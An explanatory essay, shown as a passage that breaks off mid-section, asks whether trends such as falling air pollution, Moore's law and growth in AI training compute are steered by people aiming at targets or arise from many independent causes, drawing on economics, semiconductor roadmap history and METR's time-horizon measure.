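# Straight lines on graphs: does reality drive trends, or do trends drive reality?

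## What did the 2019 post argue, and can a steered trend be detected?

Some quantities change at a nearly constant pace for decades, despite recessions, elections and inventions that seem as if they should have changed it. The best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. In a short blog post, *Does Reality Drive Straight Lines On Graphs* (2019), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander considers what to conclude when a law or an invention has no visible effect on such a trend. He suggests that people sometimes keep the trend steady themselves, by working harder when it falls behind the pace they expect and easing off when it runs ahead. This is a *steered trend*, and it can look the same whether or not any particular law passes. The post does not discuss AI; Alexander made that connection in other posts, and later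 writers took it up.

Many of these graphs use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. A quantity that starts at *A* and grows by a constant percentage is multiplied by the same factor *r* every year. Since its logarithm after *t* years is log(*A* × *r*^*t*) = log *A* + *t* log *r*, this *exponential trend* is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

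### From the "Gods Of Straight Lines" to the thermostat

The puzzle goes back to Alexander's November 2018 post *Is Science Slowing Down?*, which he wrote after a conference on a finding by four economists that steady progress in chips, crops and other fields has taken more and more researchers. Alexander thought this should surprise nobody. He calculated that if economic growth rose in proportion to the number of researchers, the 2% annual growth of 1930 would now be about 50%, and someone earning $30,000 in 2000 would have earned $50 million in 2018. He proposed treating constant progress from exponentially rising inputs as the default.

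Someone at the conference objected that the world must eventually run out of researchers. Alexander jokingly answered that the "Gods Of Straight Lines" were stronger than common sense, which had been wrong about Moore's law for decades. He also briefly mentioned AI as a possible replacement for the missing researchers. He admitted that he had no mechanism to explain the straight lines, and that trends sometimes break, as they did in the Industrial Revolution. The only model he suggested treated a year's progress as the sum of a thousand random coin flips.

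The 2019 post starts from a graph of four air pollutants in the United States, all falling since 1980, with a marker at 1990 for the Clean Air Act. Some of Alexander's readers had argued that the act did nothing, because the decline was the same before and after it. The libertarian Mercatus Center had made the same argument about workplace safety and OSHA, the federal agency that regulates it. Alexander had always taken such arguments seriously, but then he tried applying one to Moore's law. In 1980 engineers invented excimer-laser lithography, which prints circuit patterns on silicon with short-wavelength light, and the transistor graph does not bend at that date either. The same reasoning would imply that neither the laser nor any other advance in chipmaking had any effect, which cannot be right, because something made transistors smaller.

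One explanation is the *thousand-coin-flips model*, in which each cause is too small to see. Alexander found it more satisfying to suppose that physics allowed transistors to shrink at this rate, and that companies such as Intel noticed the rate and committed themselves to it. If one part of the technology advanced quickly, they could relax elsewhere, and if another part stalled, they put more resources into it until it moved. That makes the industry a *control system*, which compares a quantity with a target and acts to cancel any deviation, as a thermostat does. A big enough shock would overwhelm it, but none came in this period.

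He then asked whether clean air works the same way. Suppose voters insist on air that is 2% cleaner every year. After a year with a 10% improvement, environmental groups lose interest and nothing happens for five years. After a year with only 1%, angry voters threaten incumbents, and politicians quickly find the other 1%. In that case, pollution falls by 2% a year on average, and the Clean Air Act is one of the tools that keep it falling. Without the act, another tool would have had the same effect.

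In such a world, an invention that cuts pollution affects something other than pollution. If politicians would otherwise have pressured carmakers, the invention changes the price of cars. Alexander added that if carmakers also hold prices to a target, they would skimp on safety to get back to it, and the effect would appear in road deaths. This last step seems backwards because, as the commenter ec429 pointed out, a cheaper way to cut pollution leaves carmakers with money to spare, so safety should improve, if anything. The general idea that the effect appears somewhere other than in pollution still holds.

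Alexander worried that he had built "a fully general excuse", because anyone whose favourite policy had no visible effect on a trend could now say that a control system had offset it. He claimed only to be a little slower to accept an unchanged trend as evidence that a policy had done nothing.

### Many small causes, or one thermostat

In the coin-flip model, suppose a year's progress is the number of heads in 1,000 flips, where each flip represents an invention, rule or managerial fix that may or may not succeed. The average is 500 heads. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from that average, is √(1,000 × ½ × ½), or about 16 heads, so yearly progress varies by about 3%. Removing one flip lowers the average by half a head, or 0.1%, which is about a thirtieth of the standard deviation. Over 25 years, the average total is 12,500 heads and the standard deviation is about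 79, or 0.6%, so the running total stays close to a straight line even though nobody is steering it.

The weak point is the assumption that the flips are independent. A recession or a change of government moves hundreds of them at once, and such a shared shock ought to show on the graph. A line that stays smooth through large shared shocks is therefore some evidence for steering.

To illustrate the control system, suppose pollution is at 100, the public will accept 98 next year, and pollution would fall to 99.5 without new effort.

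| | With the law | Without the law |
|---|---|---|
| Level at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Fall without new effort | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fall from the law | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fall from other measures | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Level a year later | 98 | 98 |

The pollution graph is the same in both columns, but without the law, other measures have to cut three times as much pollution. If they could cut at most 1.2, they couldn't fully make up for the missing law, so pollution would end the year at 98.3 and the line would kink.

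Economists know this problem as "Friedman's thermostat". In *The Fed's Thermostat*, Friedman (2003) compared American inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature in a room with no thermostat, and inflation afterwards to the temperature in a room with a fairly good one. He used the identity *MV* = *Py*, which says that the quantity of money times its velocity (how often a dollar changes hands) equals the price level times output. Velocity climbed to nearly 20% above its trend by 1997 and then fell back. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, held money growth to 3.2% a year while velocity was rising and let it run at 7.5% while velocity was falling, and inflation stayed low and fairly steady. Someone who plotted only money and prices would see money growth more than double while inflation barely changed, and might conclude that money has no effect on prices.

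The economist Nick Rowe illustrated this with a parable about a car, reprinted in *Milton Friedman's thermostat* (Durusau, 2012). A passenger who knows nothing about cars watches a skilled driver hold a constant speed over hills. The speed stays the same however the pedal and the slope change, so the passenger concludes that neither affects it. Including both in a regression does not help, because they are perfectly correlated. According to Rowe, a less skilled driver does not help either, because the remaining changes in speed reflect the driver's mistakes and can even make the pedal appear to slow the car.

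Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, measured how thoroughly a controller can hide its own workings. In his simplest simulation the controller changes its output *O* at a rate proportional to the gap between a target *R* and the current level *P*, and the level is that output plus an outside disturbance *D*:

d*O*/d*t* = *k*(*R* − *P*), *P* = *O* + *D*

When the target was fixed and the disturbance wandered at random, the correlation between output and level was 0.002, even though output acts directly on the level. Output and disturbance are linked only through the level, but their correlation was −0.999. Collecting more data does not change this pattern. In Alexander's example, *P* is pollution, *O* is political effort and *D* is everything else that pushes pollution up or down. The controller is very hard to detect from a graph of *P* alone, but a record of *O*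 and *D* would reveal it.

### The replies

The post drew 155 comments, some of which improve on it. A reader called Calion accepted the control-system argument but drew the opposite conclusion, that federal regulation was not necessary for cleaner air if something else would have replaced the act. Alexander answered that politicians would have had to fall back on less efficient methods, and that without the act or any other plausible method the system would have broken. Several readers noticed that this answer assumes the act was the best tool available. The graph is equally consistent with a clumsy act that crowded out something cheaper. Settling the dispute would require knowing what each way of getting the same air quality would have cost, which pollution levels don't show.

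Other readers criticized the graph. A professor of atmospheric science pointed out that the 1990 law amended an act of 1970, and that the federal standards for sulfur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and carbon monoxide date from 1971 and the one for lead from 1978. A graph that begins in 1980 therefore doesn't show pollution levels before these standards. Douglas Knight replied that the 1990 amendments introduced new tools against two of the four pollutants, including tradable permits, so one might still expect some change of slope. But the new rules gradually tightened existing regulation and took about ten years to phase in, so they were unlikely to produce a visible kink.

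Lead pollution does not follow the neat line. Regulators began to phase lead out of petrol in 1973, cars that ran only on unleaded followed from 1975, and lead pollution plunged before levelling off near zero. Alexander can explain this as a push strong enough to overwhelm the controller. But that flexibility is a weakness if any break in a line can be attributed to a big event while a smooth line is taken as evidence of steering.

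A commenter named Briefling suggested a more mundane explanation, that the trend is a random walk with a bias, the act did change the bias, and there are too few years of data to tell. The coin example shows how plausible this is. If a law permanently raised the chance of heads from 50% to 51%, speeding up progress by 2%, ten years would bring 100 extra heads. But the difference between one decade and the next already has a standard deviation of about 71 heads. It would take about 20 years on each side of the law for the gap to reach two standard deviations, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

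Some trends look straight only because of how the data were produced. One reader linked to a graph of London's air quality that shows no visible effect from the Clean Air Act of 1956. Another reader downloaded the data and reported that the points before 1993 came from linear interpolation.

The most serious objection came from MostlyCredibleHulk, who imagined a city with a falling murder rate that starts sacrificing a chicken every Tuesday. The rate keeps falling as before, so why not call the chicken part of the murder control system? The murder graph alone can't settle this, but data on the city's effort could. If the sacrifices prevent murders and the city steers toward a target rate, police work and spending should decrease once the sacrifices begin. If they continue unchanged, the sacrifices did nothing.

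### What research can separate

Alexander asked whether anyone knew of research that could tell the two worlds apart. One commenter pointed out that the standard method is to compare places that came under a policy with similar places that did not. The Clean Air Act suits this method well because the 1970 amendments put stricter rules on industry in "nonattainment" counties, where pollution exceeded a federal ceiling. The law works like a thermostat, since it tightens controls where measured pollution is above the limit.

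Chay and Greenstone (2003), in *Air Quality, Infant Mortality, and the Clean Air Act of 1970*, compared counties under stricter and looser rules to study particulates (soot and dust) in the first year of the new regime. Stricter status was associated with sharp falls in both particulates and infant deaths between 1971 and 1972. A national mood in favour of clean air would not by itself make pollution fall more in counties with stricter rules, so this is good evidence that the law cut pollution where it applied. The study covers only one year, and it doesn't show what states or cities would have done if Congress had never acted. Comparing by county also puts some places in the wrong group, because before 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the status for whole air-quality regions.

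The same approach gives a much weaker result for sulfur dioxide. Concentrations fell by about 80% over three decades, but Greenstone found that stricter regulatory status brought only modest reductions, and he generally could not rule out zero effect. He also found that regulators paid little attention to the statutory rule when they chose the counties, so the link from measured pollution to regulation was weak. Comparing counties excludes the effect of rules that apply equally to all of them, so the law may have reduced pollution nationally by more than these estimates suggest.

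Still, sulfur dioxide was falling before 1970. *Analyzing National Air Quality Trends*, from the free-market Mackinac Center, reports a drop of about 40% between 1962 and 1969 at 21 urban monitors, and of more than 60% nationally between 1974 and 1997, or roughly 7% a year in the 1960s and 4% a year later. Cities and states already had rules before 1970, so the early fall does not show that pollution declines without regulation. The slowdown is awkward for Alexander's argument too, since nobody was holding the decline to a fixed percentage each year.

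County comparisons isolate the effect of one policy. In a lecture to environmental economists, *Costs, Benefits, and Incidence of Environmental Policy in the Twenty First Century*, Shapiro (2021) contrasted this with studying the whole time series, where policy is one possible cause alongside outsourcing, productivity growth and changing tastes. The main attempt to do this is his own paper with Reed Walker, *Why is Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing Declining?* (Shapiro and Walker 2015). U.S. factory emissions of the main air pollutants fell by 60% between 1990 and 2008 while output grew. Shapiro and Walker used data on 1,440 products to separate the effects of total output, product mix and pollution per unit of each product, and found that emissions fell because factories made the same products with less pollution.

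To find out why, they built a model in which firms choose how much to spend on cutting pollution, and calculated the single emissions tax that would have led firms to behave as they did. That implied tax more than doubled. They then changed one influence at a time in the model, holding the others at 1990 levels. For nitrogen oxides, foreign competition alone would have cut emissions by about 5% by 2008, and domestic productivity alone would have barely changed them. Regulation alone accounts for most of the fall.

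The model infers "regulation" from the emissions it is supposed to explain, so it could attribute any unmodelled cause of cleaner production to regulation. The implied tax was therefore checked against two known cases. When a permit-trading scheme for nitrogen oxides began in the eastern states in 2003, the implied tax on the affected industries there rose by about 230% relative to others. For carbon dioxide, which was largely unregulated, it stayed flat.

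This is strong evidence that clean-air rules had an effect, but not evidence against steering. The model's counterfactual, in which regulation did not tighten, freezes all the rules and lets nobody introduce a substitute. If Alexander is right, a researcher would get this same result, because regulation as a whole drives the trend even though any one statute is replaceable.

The cleanest way to test workplace safety inspections would be to choose workplaces to inspect at random, then compare their injuries with those at the workplaces that weren't chosen. Such a comparison could show that inspections reduce injuries even if they don't visibly change the national trend. If an inspection cut a workplace's injuries by a tenth, and inspectors reached one workplace in a hundred each year, the overall injury rate would fall by 0.1%. Even a randomized comparison would not show whether insurers,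 unions or state governments would have done OSHA's work if it had never existed.

### Does a surprise last?

Alexander's own example contains a direct test for steering, which none of these designs provides. If pollution starts at 100 and is expected to fall 2% a year, a lucky 10% fall in the first year takes it to 90. If nobody is steering, pollution then resumes falling 2% a year and reaches 81 five years later. If people are steering toward the old path, they ease off, and five years later pollution is still around 90, close to the 89 expected on that path. Steering therefore shows up as surprises that are later offset instead of persisting. The coins behave like the unsteered case, since after a freak year with 550 heads the best guess for the next year is still 500.

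To turn this into statistics, let *x* be the gap between the (logarithmic) level and its expected path, λ the share of the gap that people close each year, and *e* the new surprise:

*x*(this year) = (1 − λ) × *x*(last year) + *e*

If λ is zero, the effect of every surprise is permanent. If λ is one half, a gap of 8% shrinks to 4%, then 2%, then 1%. Statisticians call a test of whether λ is zero a unit-root test.

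This test can give the wrong answer in both directions. Alexander describes voters who want air 2% cleaner *than the year before*. After a lucky year, voters following that rule would demand another 2% from the new level of 90, steering the rate but letting the level drift. Central banks that target inflation do the same with prices, so a lasting surprise in the level does not rule out steering. Conversely, a windy year or a faulty monitor can make the air look clean once, and the gap closes the next year without anyone's help. Enforcement and spending distinguish the cases, because they slacken after good years and pick up after bad ones only when the trend is being steered.

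Data are also scarce. If people close a tenth of the gap each year, half of a surprise remains after six and a half years, so a forty-year record covers only about six such periods. Even the yearly points may not be actual measurements. The emissions that Shapiro and Walker plotted come from inventories for six years between 1990 and 2008, with straight lines drawn in between. The test also needs a path to measure surprises against. For air pollution, the researcher has to guess that path from the same data, because Alexander invented the 2% figure and no government ever published it as a target.

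## Was Moore's law a forecast, a target or a fact about technology?

Chips are a better case than clean air for studying steering, because the chip industry eventually wrote down its targets, with dates. But Moore's law began as a forecast about cost. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Packaging a chip cost about the same however many components it held, so adding more lowered the packaging cost per component. But a larger circuit was more likely to contain a defect, and one defect could ruin the whole chip.

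A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose each chip costs *C* to make, holds *n* components and works with probability e^(−*an*), where *a* is the average number of fatal defects per component. The cost per working component is then

*C* / (*n* × e^(−*an*))

The cost per component is lowest when *n* = 1/*a*, so halving the defect rate doubles the number of components that minimizes it. Moore plotted this number for the years up to 1965 using five data points, found that it had doubled about every year, and extended the line to 65,000 components in 1975. His forecast didn't depend on smaller components. Flamm (2004) points out in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* that Moore thought components of the existing size would be enough, on a chip about the size of a small pizza.

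The forecast came true by different means. In 1975 Moore calculated that components per chip had risen about 65,000-fold since 1960. Finer features accounted for a factor of 32 and larger chips for a factor of 20. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", mostly designers wasting less space. He expected features and chip sizes to keep improving at the same rate but thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Engineers were developing a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device (CCD), which packed components almost as tightly as possible. Once CCDs were on the market, he reasoned, there would be little space left to save, and doubling would slow to every two years by about 1980.

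CCD memories then failed commercially because natural background radiation interfered with them. The slowdown came almost immediately instead of after five years, so Moore was right about the new slope but too optimistic about the number of components.

### How much of the straightness is in the graph

Moore's 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968. In 1979 he explained that he had struggled to find products from those years that came close to the limit of what was possible. Omitting lesser chips is fair in a graph of the manufacturing frontier, but they would have fallen below the line. In 1977 his Intel co-founder Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in *Science* with a label that no longer specified complex chips. Readers saw what looked like almost twenty years of uninterrupted growth in chips generally.

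The definition also changed after 1975, as attention shifted to DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers. Manufacturers quadrupled the number of bits on a DRAM chip every three years, and Flamm traces the popular version of the law, a doubling every 18 months, to this rate. Density grew more slowly because the chips were also getting larger, by a factor of about 1.4 per generation. Dividing 4 by 1.4 gives a 2.9-fold increase in density every three years, or a doubling every two years.

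That is close to the doubling time of about 26 months among 43 DRAM chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. The fitted curve explains 76% of the variation in their density. Either a steered trend or a random walk with a steady upward bias would produce a fit like this, so the fit is weak evidence about steering. And anyone who can choose among doubling times of 12, 18, 24 and 26 months, and among components per chip, density and speed, can find a version of the law that holds in most periods. But redefinition can't explain why memory density stayed near a single curve for almost two decades.

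### From a forecast to a schedule

Moore said in 2005 that he doubted anyone had planned a business around his 1975 forecast. If he was right, the industry kept up its early doubling without using the law as a target.

International competition changed this. Around 1980, American companies tried to get ahead by building the 64-kilobit memory chip with techniques intended for its successor, and almost all ran into delays. Their Japanese rivals, which had just completed a government-subsidised research programme, upgraded their existing 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. The first companies to sell a new memory chip could expand production and cut costs before anyone else, so latecomers had to match prices that had already fallen steeply. Motorola and Texas Instruments kept pace only by redesigning their chips at enormous expense. A few years earlier, such delays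 would have held back the whole generation of chips, but this time the chips came out on schedule, and by 1983 Japanese companies had three quarters of the world DRAM market.

Companies lost out to competitors if they fell behind the usual pace, or if they delayed a product by attempting too much at once. Flamm describes Moore's law through the 1980s as a self-reinforcing expectation, in which companies kept to a three-year schedule because they believed their competitors would, even if a slower one would have been more profitable for all of them. Moore came to call the law more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Carver Mead, the Caltech engineer usually credited with naming it, said that to someone working in the industry it felt like a matter of human activity and belief, not a law of physics.

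The historian Christophe Lécuyer argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) that Moore created the law as a management tool, to drive innovation at Fairchild and Intel, sell their chips and beat their competitors. Intel could not stay on the curve alone, because it depended on other companies for materials and manufacturing equipment. Moore and his associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry, and later set up roadmaps to control the direction and pace of innovation. Noyce's article fits this account. Moore's recollection that nobody was paying attention in 1975 fits it less well, but he was recalling this thirty years later, which is weak evidence about motives. Alexander imagined companies noticing a rate that physics allowed and committing themselves to it, whereas in Lécuyer's account one leading company had a commercial interest in persuading everyone else to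 commit.

In the chip industry, a *roadmap* is a shared, dated schedule of technical targets. Spencer and Seidel's *International Technology Roadmaps* gives an insiders' account of the first ones from SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers. In November 1992, about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Texas, with Moore as general chair, to work out what the next five generations of chips would need. When planners updated the roadmap in 1994, they assumed that complexity would quadruple every three years for another 15 years. Many experts doubted this, but they couldn't agree on a slower rate, so the planners kept Moore's law as their working assumption.

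The schedule solved a coordination problem. A new generation of chips requires new machines for printing circuits, new masks and light-sensitive coatings, and new instruments to check the results, all at about the same time. A supplier has no customers if it finishes two years early and delays everyone else if it finishes two years late. The 1994 roadmap gave every supplier the same date, such as 2001 for features 0.18 micrometres wide, and working groups translated it into requirements for each part of the process. The 1992 planners had also divided up the budget, allotting 35% of the cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon to lithography, the printing of circuit patterns.

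Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* explains the colour code used in later editions of the roadmap. White meant that manufacturers already had a solution, yellow that they knew of one, and red that no solution was known. Engineers called a stretch of red cells the "red brick wall". The colours showed researchers where progress was likely to stall, sometimes more than a decade ahead. The roadmaps served as the measuring part of a control system, but left the correction to companies, universities and governments, because they did not prescribe solutions or allocate research money. The roadmap became international in 1998, and a successor with a broader agenda replaced it after the 2015 edition.

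### Did the industry follow its own schedule?

Before the roadmaps, chipmakers introduced a new generation of manufacturing technology about every three years, and each one halved the area of a component. The 1992 and 1994 roadmaps kept that interval. But the 250-nanometre generation arrived a year ahead of the 1994 schedule, and in 1997 the planners adopted a two-year interval for the next one. In 1999 they proposed returning to a slower cycle, but manufacturers ignored them and introduced the 130-nanometre generation in 2001, two years after its predecessor. If the cost of processing silicon stays constant, a component gets 21% cheaper each year when its area halves every three years, and 29% cheaper when its area halves every two.

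The pace changed once roadmaps existed. Chipmakers treated the schedule as a minimum and did not slow down when they got ahead of it. Flamm thinks it may be impossible to say how much the roadmaps contributed. SEMATECH had made faster introductions a goal in 1992, and Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers were putting pressure on the rest of the industry. Announcing a faster schedule may itself have convinced suppliers to prepare for one.

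Prices were much less regular than the schedule. By Flamm's figures, DRAM prices fell by 40% a year between 1975 and 1985, by 20% a year over the following decade, and by 64% a year in the late 1990s. This is roughly what we would expect from Alexander's argument that disturbances to a steered trend show up somewhere else. But demand and trade policy also moved prices, whether or not anybody was steering the trend.

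The roadmaps also provide a published path against which to measure surprises, which was missing for air pollution. Kyu lists the targets that successive roadmaps gave for the area of a DRAM cell, the part of a memory chip that stores one bit. The table below compares the targets set in 2001 with the figure each later edition gave for its own year, the closest available guide to what the industry had achieved.

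| Year | Target set in 2001 (square micrometres) | Figure in that year's edition | Excess over target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 0.060 | 0.082 | 37% |
| 2005 | 0.038 | 0.0514 | 35% |
| 2007 | 0.025 | 0.0277 | 11% |
| 2013 | 0.0041 | 0.0047 | 15% |

By 2003 the industry was well behind. The planners relaxed their targets for the next few years but planned to catch up by 2010, keeping that year's target at 0.0122 in the 2001, 2003, 2005 and 2007 editions of the roadmap. By 2007 most of the gap had closed, and that year a breakthrough based on a radically different transistor structure extended the range of targets with known solutions. Researchers had started looking for alternatives early because the 2001 roadmap had shown that shrinking the existing design would not be enough.

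This is the best evidence here that the industry corrected its deviations from a published path, but it concerns only one component, and the figures come from the roadmaps themselves. The planners also relaxed some distant targets. In 2003 they raised the permitted cell area for 2013 by half, to 0.0061, although the industry eventually achieved a smaller area than that.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

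Keeping up with Moore's law became far more expensive. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending at about 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers by the wages of highly educated workers. Other ways of counting the industry's spending gave increases of between 8-fold and 26-fold.

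We would expect this if the industry was steering toward a target while the problems kept getting harder, because it would have to hire more and more researchers to keep the same pace. But the market for chips was growing too. By Flamm's figures, chipmaking rose from 0.13% of American GDP in 1975 to 0.77% in 1997, and a bigger market pays for more research whether or not anyone has a target.

Hiring driven by demand appears to offset the growing difficulty exactly because of how Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity. They define it as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, and they assume that the growth rate stayed constant. Under that assumption, 18 times as many researchers means one eighteenth of the productivity by definition. They also suggest that the rapid expansion of research may itself have caused much of the fall, because the industry reached the harder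 ideas sooner.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on their working paper, questions whether constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Raising density from 32 million to 64 million times its original level is a much bigger step than the first doubling, so it is not surprising that it takes more people. As with clean air, evidence of steering would have to come from the timing of the effort, and an 18-fold increase over four decades doesn't show that timing.

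### What physics and practice explain

Part of the regularity came from the physics of shrinking transistors, not from targets. In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues calculated that if engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor, κ, its current also falls by κ, so it uses 1/κ² as much power. Since κ² times as many transistors fit into the same area, the heat per square centimetre stays the same. Each transistor also switches κ times as fast. With κ = √2, a new generation has twice as many transistors in the same area, running about 40% faster, with no extra heat.

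*Dennard scaling* explains why smaller transistors were worth paying for. It also explains how planners could set requirements 15 years ahead, because they could use a simple formula to predict the properties of transistors nobody had built yet. But it doesn't predict the number of years between shrinks, and nothing in the physics made a generation take two or three years instead of five.

*Wright's law* comes closer to explaining a steady rate. It is named after Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer who observed in 1936 that costs fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

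cost = *A* × (cumulative production)^(−*w*)

If cumulative production grows exponentially, cost falls exponentially too, and the graph is a straight line on a log scale even if nobody aims for one. Suppose costs fall by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, which doubles every year. If a recession then keeps annual output flat for a year, cumulative production still rises by half and costs still fall by 12%. An industry-wide shock therefore disturbs the trend less than one might expect, so a smooth line is weaker evidence that people were working to keep to it.

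Wright's law links falling costs to growing production, but cheaper products also sell better, so the causation could run in either direction. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and J. Doyne Farmer addressed this in a 2022 paper on American military production in the Second World War, when the government ordered aircraft and tanks because it needed them, not because they had become cheaper. They attributed about half of the fall in costs to growing experience and the rest to a trend that continued over time regardless of production. This suggests that deliberately raising production can lower costs, but that much of the decline would happen anyway. It is uncertain how far this applies to chips, because a few years of wartime manufacturing are very different from decades of miniaturisation.

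Farmer and Lafond had already studied how shocks affect the costs of 53 technologies in a 2016 paper, *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* In their model, each year's cost is the previous year's cost changed by a typical percentage and a random shock that is never undone. When they tested the model's forecasts on past data, the errors grew over time much as the model implied. If people had been steering costs back to a fixed path, the errors should eventually have stopped growing. This is evidence against the idea that technological trends generally arise because people steer toward a fixed path, though people could still be steering the yearly rate. Few of these technologies had anything like the chip industry's roadmap, so the finding does not conflict with the recovery in DRAM cells.

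### Where the targets failed

Dennard scaling works only if the voltage falls as transistors shrink. By the mid-2000s engineers could not lower the voltage much further without too much current leaking through transistors that were supposed to be off. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else shrinks and speeds up as before, each transistor uses as much power as its larger predecessor, so putting twice as many in the same area doubles the heat.

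Designers responded by holding back the clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. Intel's original Pentium ran at 66 megahertz in 1993, and by 2002 the company was selling a processor that ran at 3 gigahertz, about 45 times as fast. The roadmaps of the time scheduled several times that speed for 2010. Yet Kyu, writing after 2017, describes typical speeds as just "greater than 3-GHz". Manufacturers used the additional transistors to put several processor cores on each chip instead. Clock speed had dated targets and a long record of exponential growth, but these weren't enough to sustain the trend once the easy way of increasing it was gone.

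Density stayed on trend for longer. Intel took about three years instead of two to move from its 22-nanometre generation in 2012 to 14 nanometres in 2015, and its 10-nanometre chips reached volume production only in 2019, years late. For DRAM, the 2009 and 2011 roadmaps set a target of 0.0013 square micrometres per cell for 2017, but the figure in the 2017 edition was 0.00265, twice as large. The nearest target without a known solution was then four years away, compared with 12 years in the 2001 edition. Correcting delays had also become very costly. The price of a chip factory had doubled about every four years, to $14 billion in 2015, and only the largest companies could afford to keep up.

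Recent growth in transistor counts again depends on whether one counts per processor or per piece of silicon. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors on one piece of silicon. Its Blackwell processor, announced in 2024, has 208 billion on two joined pieces. The number per processor more than doubled in two years, while the number per piece rose by 30%. Both processors are made with versions of the same manufacturing process, so most of the additional transistors came from using more silicon.

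## What keeps the trends in AI compute and capability so regular?

AI developers have also kept a trend going by using more silicon. *Training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has grown much faster than chips have improved, because developers buy more chips every year and run them for longer. Companies choose how much compute to buy, so a steady trend in compute reflects budgets, chip supply and expectations. A steady trend in capability is harder to explain, because developers can't choose a level of capability in the same way. They pay for compute, data and researchers, then find out what the finished model can do.

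### A trend that companies pay for

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which the research group updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models (the most advanced of their time) grows about fivefold a year, so it doubles every 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold for the period since 2020. The growth can come from three places:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second on each chip × seconds of training

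Epoch AI found that training runs for these models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, which leaves a factor of about 3.6 a year for more and faster chips. If a dollar also buys 1.4 times as much computing speed each year, spending on chips for the largest runs would have to grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year. On a logarithmic scale, spending would then account for nearly 60% of the growth in training compute, and longer runs and cheaper computing for about 20% each. Epoch AI's estimate for longer runs is higher, at about a third of all scaling, but it covers the period since 2018.

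The supply of chips has grown more slowly and less evenly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Epoch AI explains that Anthropic and OpenAI could expand faster than the rest of the world because their revenue and funding were growing rapidly.

Compute could grow exponentially without anyone setting a target. If better models bring in more money and companies spend most of it on compute for the next models, compute grows like savings at compound interest. The growth rate stays steady only if each dollar spent on compute keeps attracting about the same amount of new money, which depends on what investors expect the compute to achieve.

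### What more compute is expected to buy

For chips, Dennard scaling told planners what a smaller transistor would be able to do. AI developers have *scaling laws*, fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an influential set for language models in 2020, and researchers at DeepMind revised it in 2022. If developers increase model size and data in the best proportion, the formula is roughly

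prediction error = *E* + *k* × *C*^(−*b*)

where *C* is training compute, *E* is the error that no amount of compute removes, and *k* and *b* are numbers fitted to experiments. The error measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. With *b* = 0.15, close to what the 2022 results imply, five times as much compute removes about a fifth of the reducible error. If compute grows fivefold every year, the reducible error therefore falls by a fifth every year, much as costs fall under Wright's law.

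OpenAI used such a formula to plan a single large purchase. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 describes predicting the model's final error from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute. But like Dennard's scaling law, this kind of formula doesn't determine how quickly anyone will buy the next increase in compute. It also rests on past experiments, whereas Dennard reasoned from physics. And a lower prediction error doesn't translate directly into the ability to do a particular job.

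Company leaders have cited these curves as a reason to spend. In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that developers could apparently spend any amount and get predictable gains. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave a different reason, telling investors in July 2024 that underinvesting in AI was a much greater risk for Google than overinvesting. His reason is closer to what drove the race between memory-chip makers, who kept up because they expected their competitors to.

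Neither statement is a shared, dated schedule like the chip roadmaps. In *Straight lines on graphs*, Joel Becker, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, asserts that a belief in regular progress drives the goals and forecasts of major AI companies, but he gives no examples. So the evidence for a common target is weak. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research. The threshold applies only if AI is plausibly the cause of the speed-up. It is an alarm rather than a target, because a company steering toward a target would also respond when progress was too slow.

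### How METR measures a time horizon

METR produces the best-known graph of AI capability over time. Its first step, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, is to time people. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent, which is a model with tools that can act over many steps, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

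probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*s*)

Here *t* is the time a human expert needs, *s* sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the *time horizon*, the value of *t* at which that probability is one half. An agent with a horizon of two hours and *s* = 1 would have an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task.

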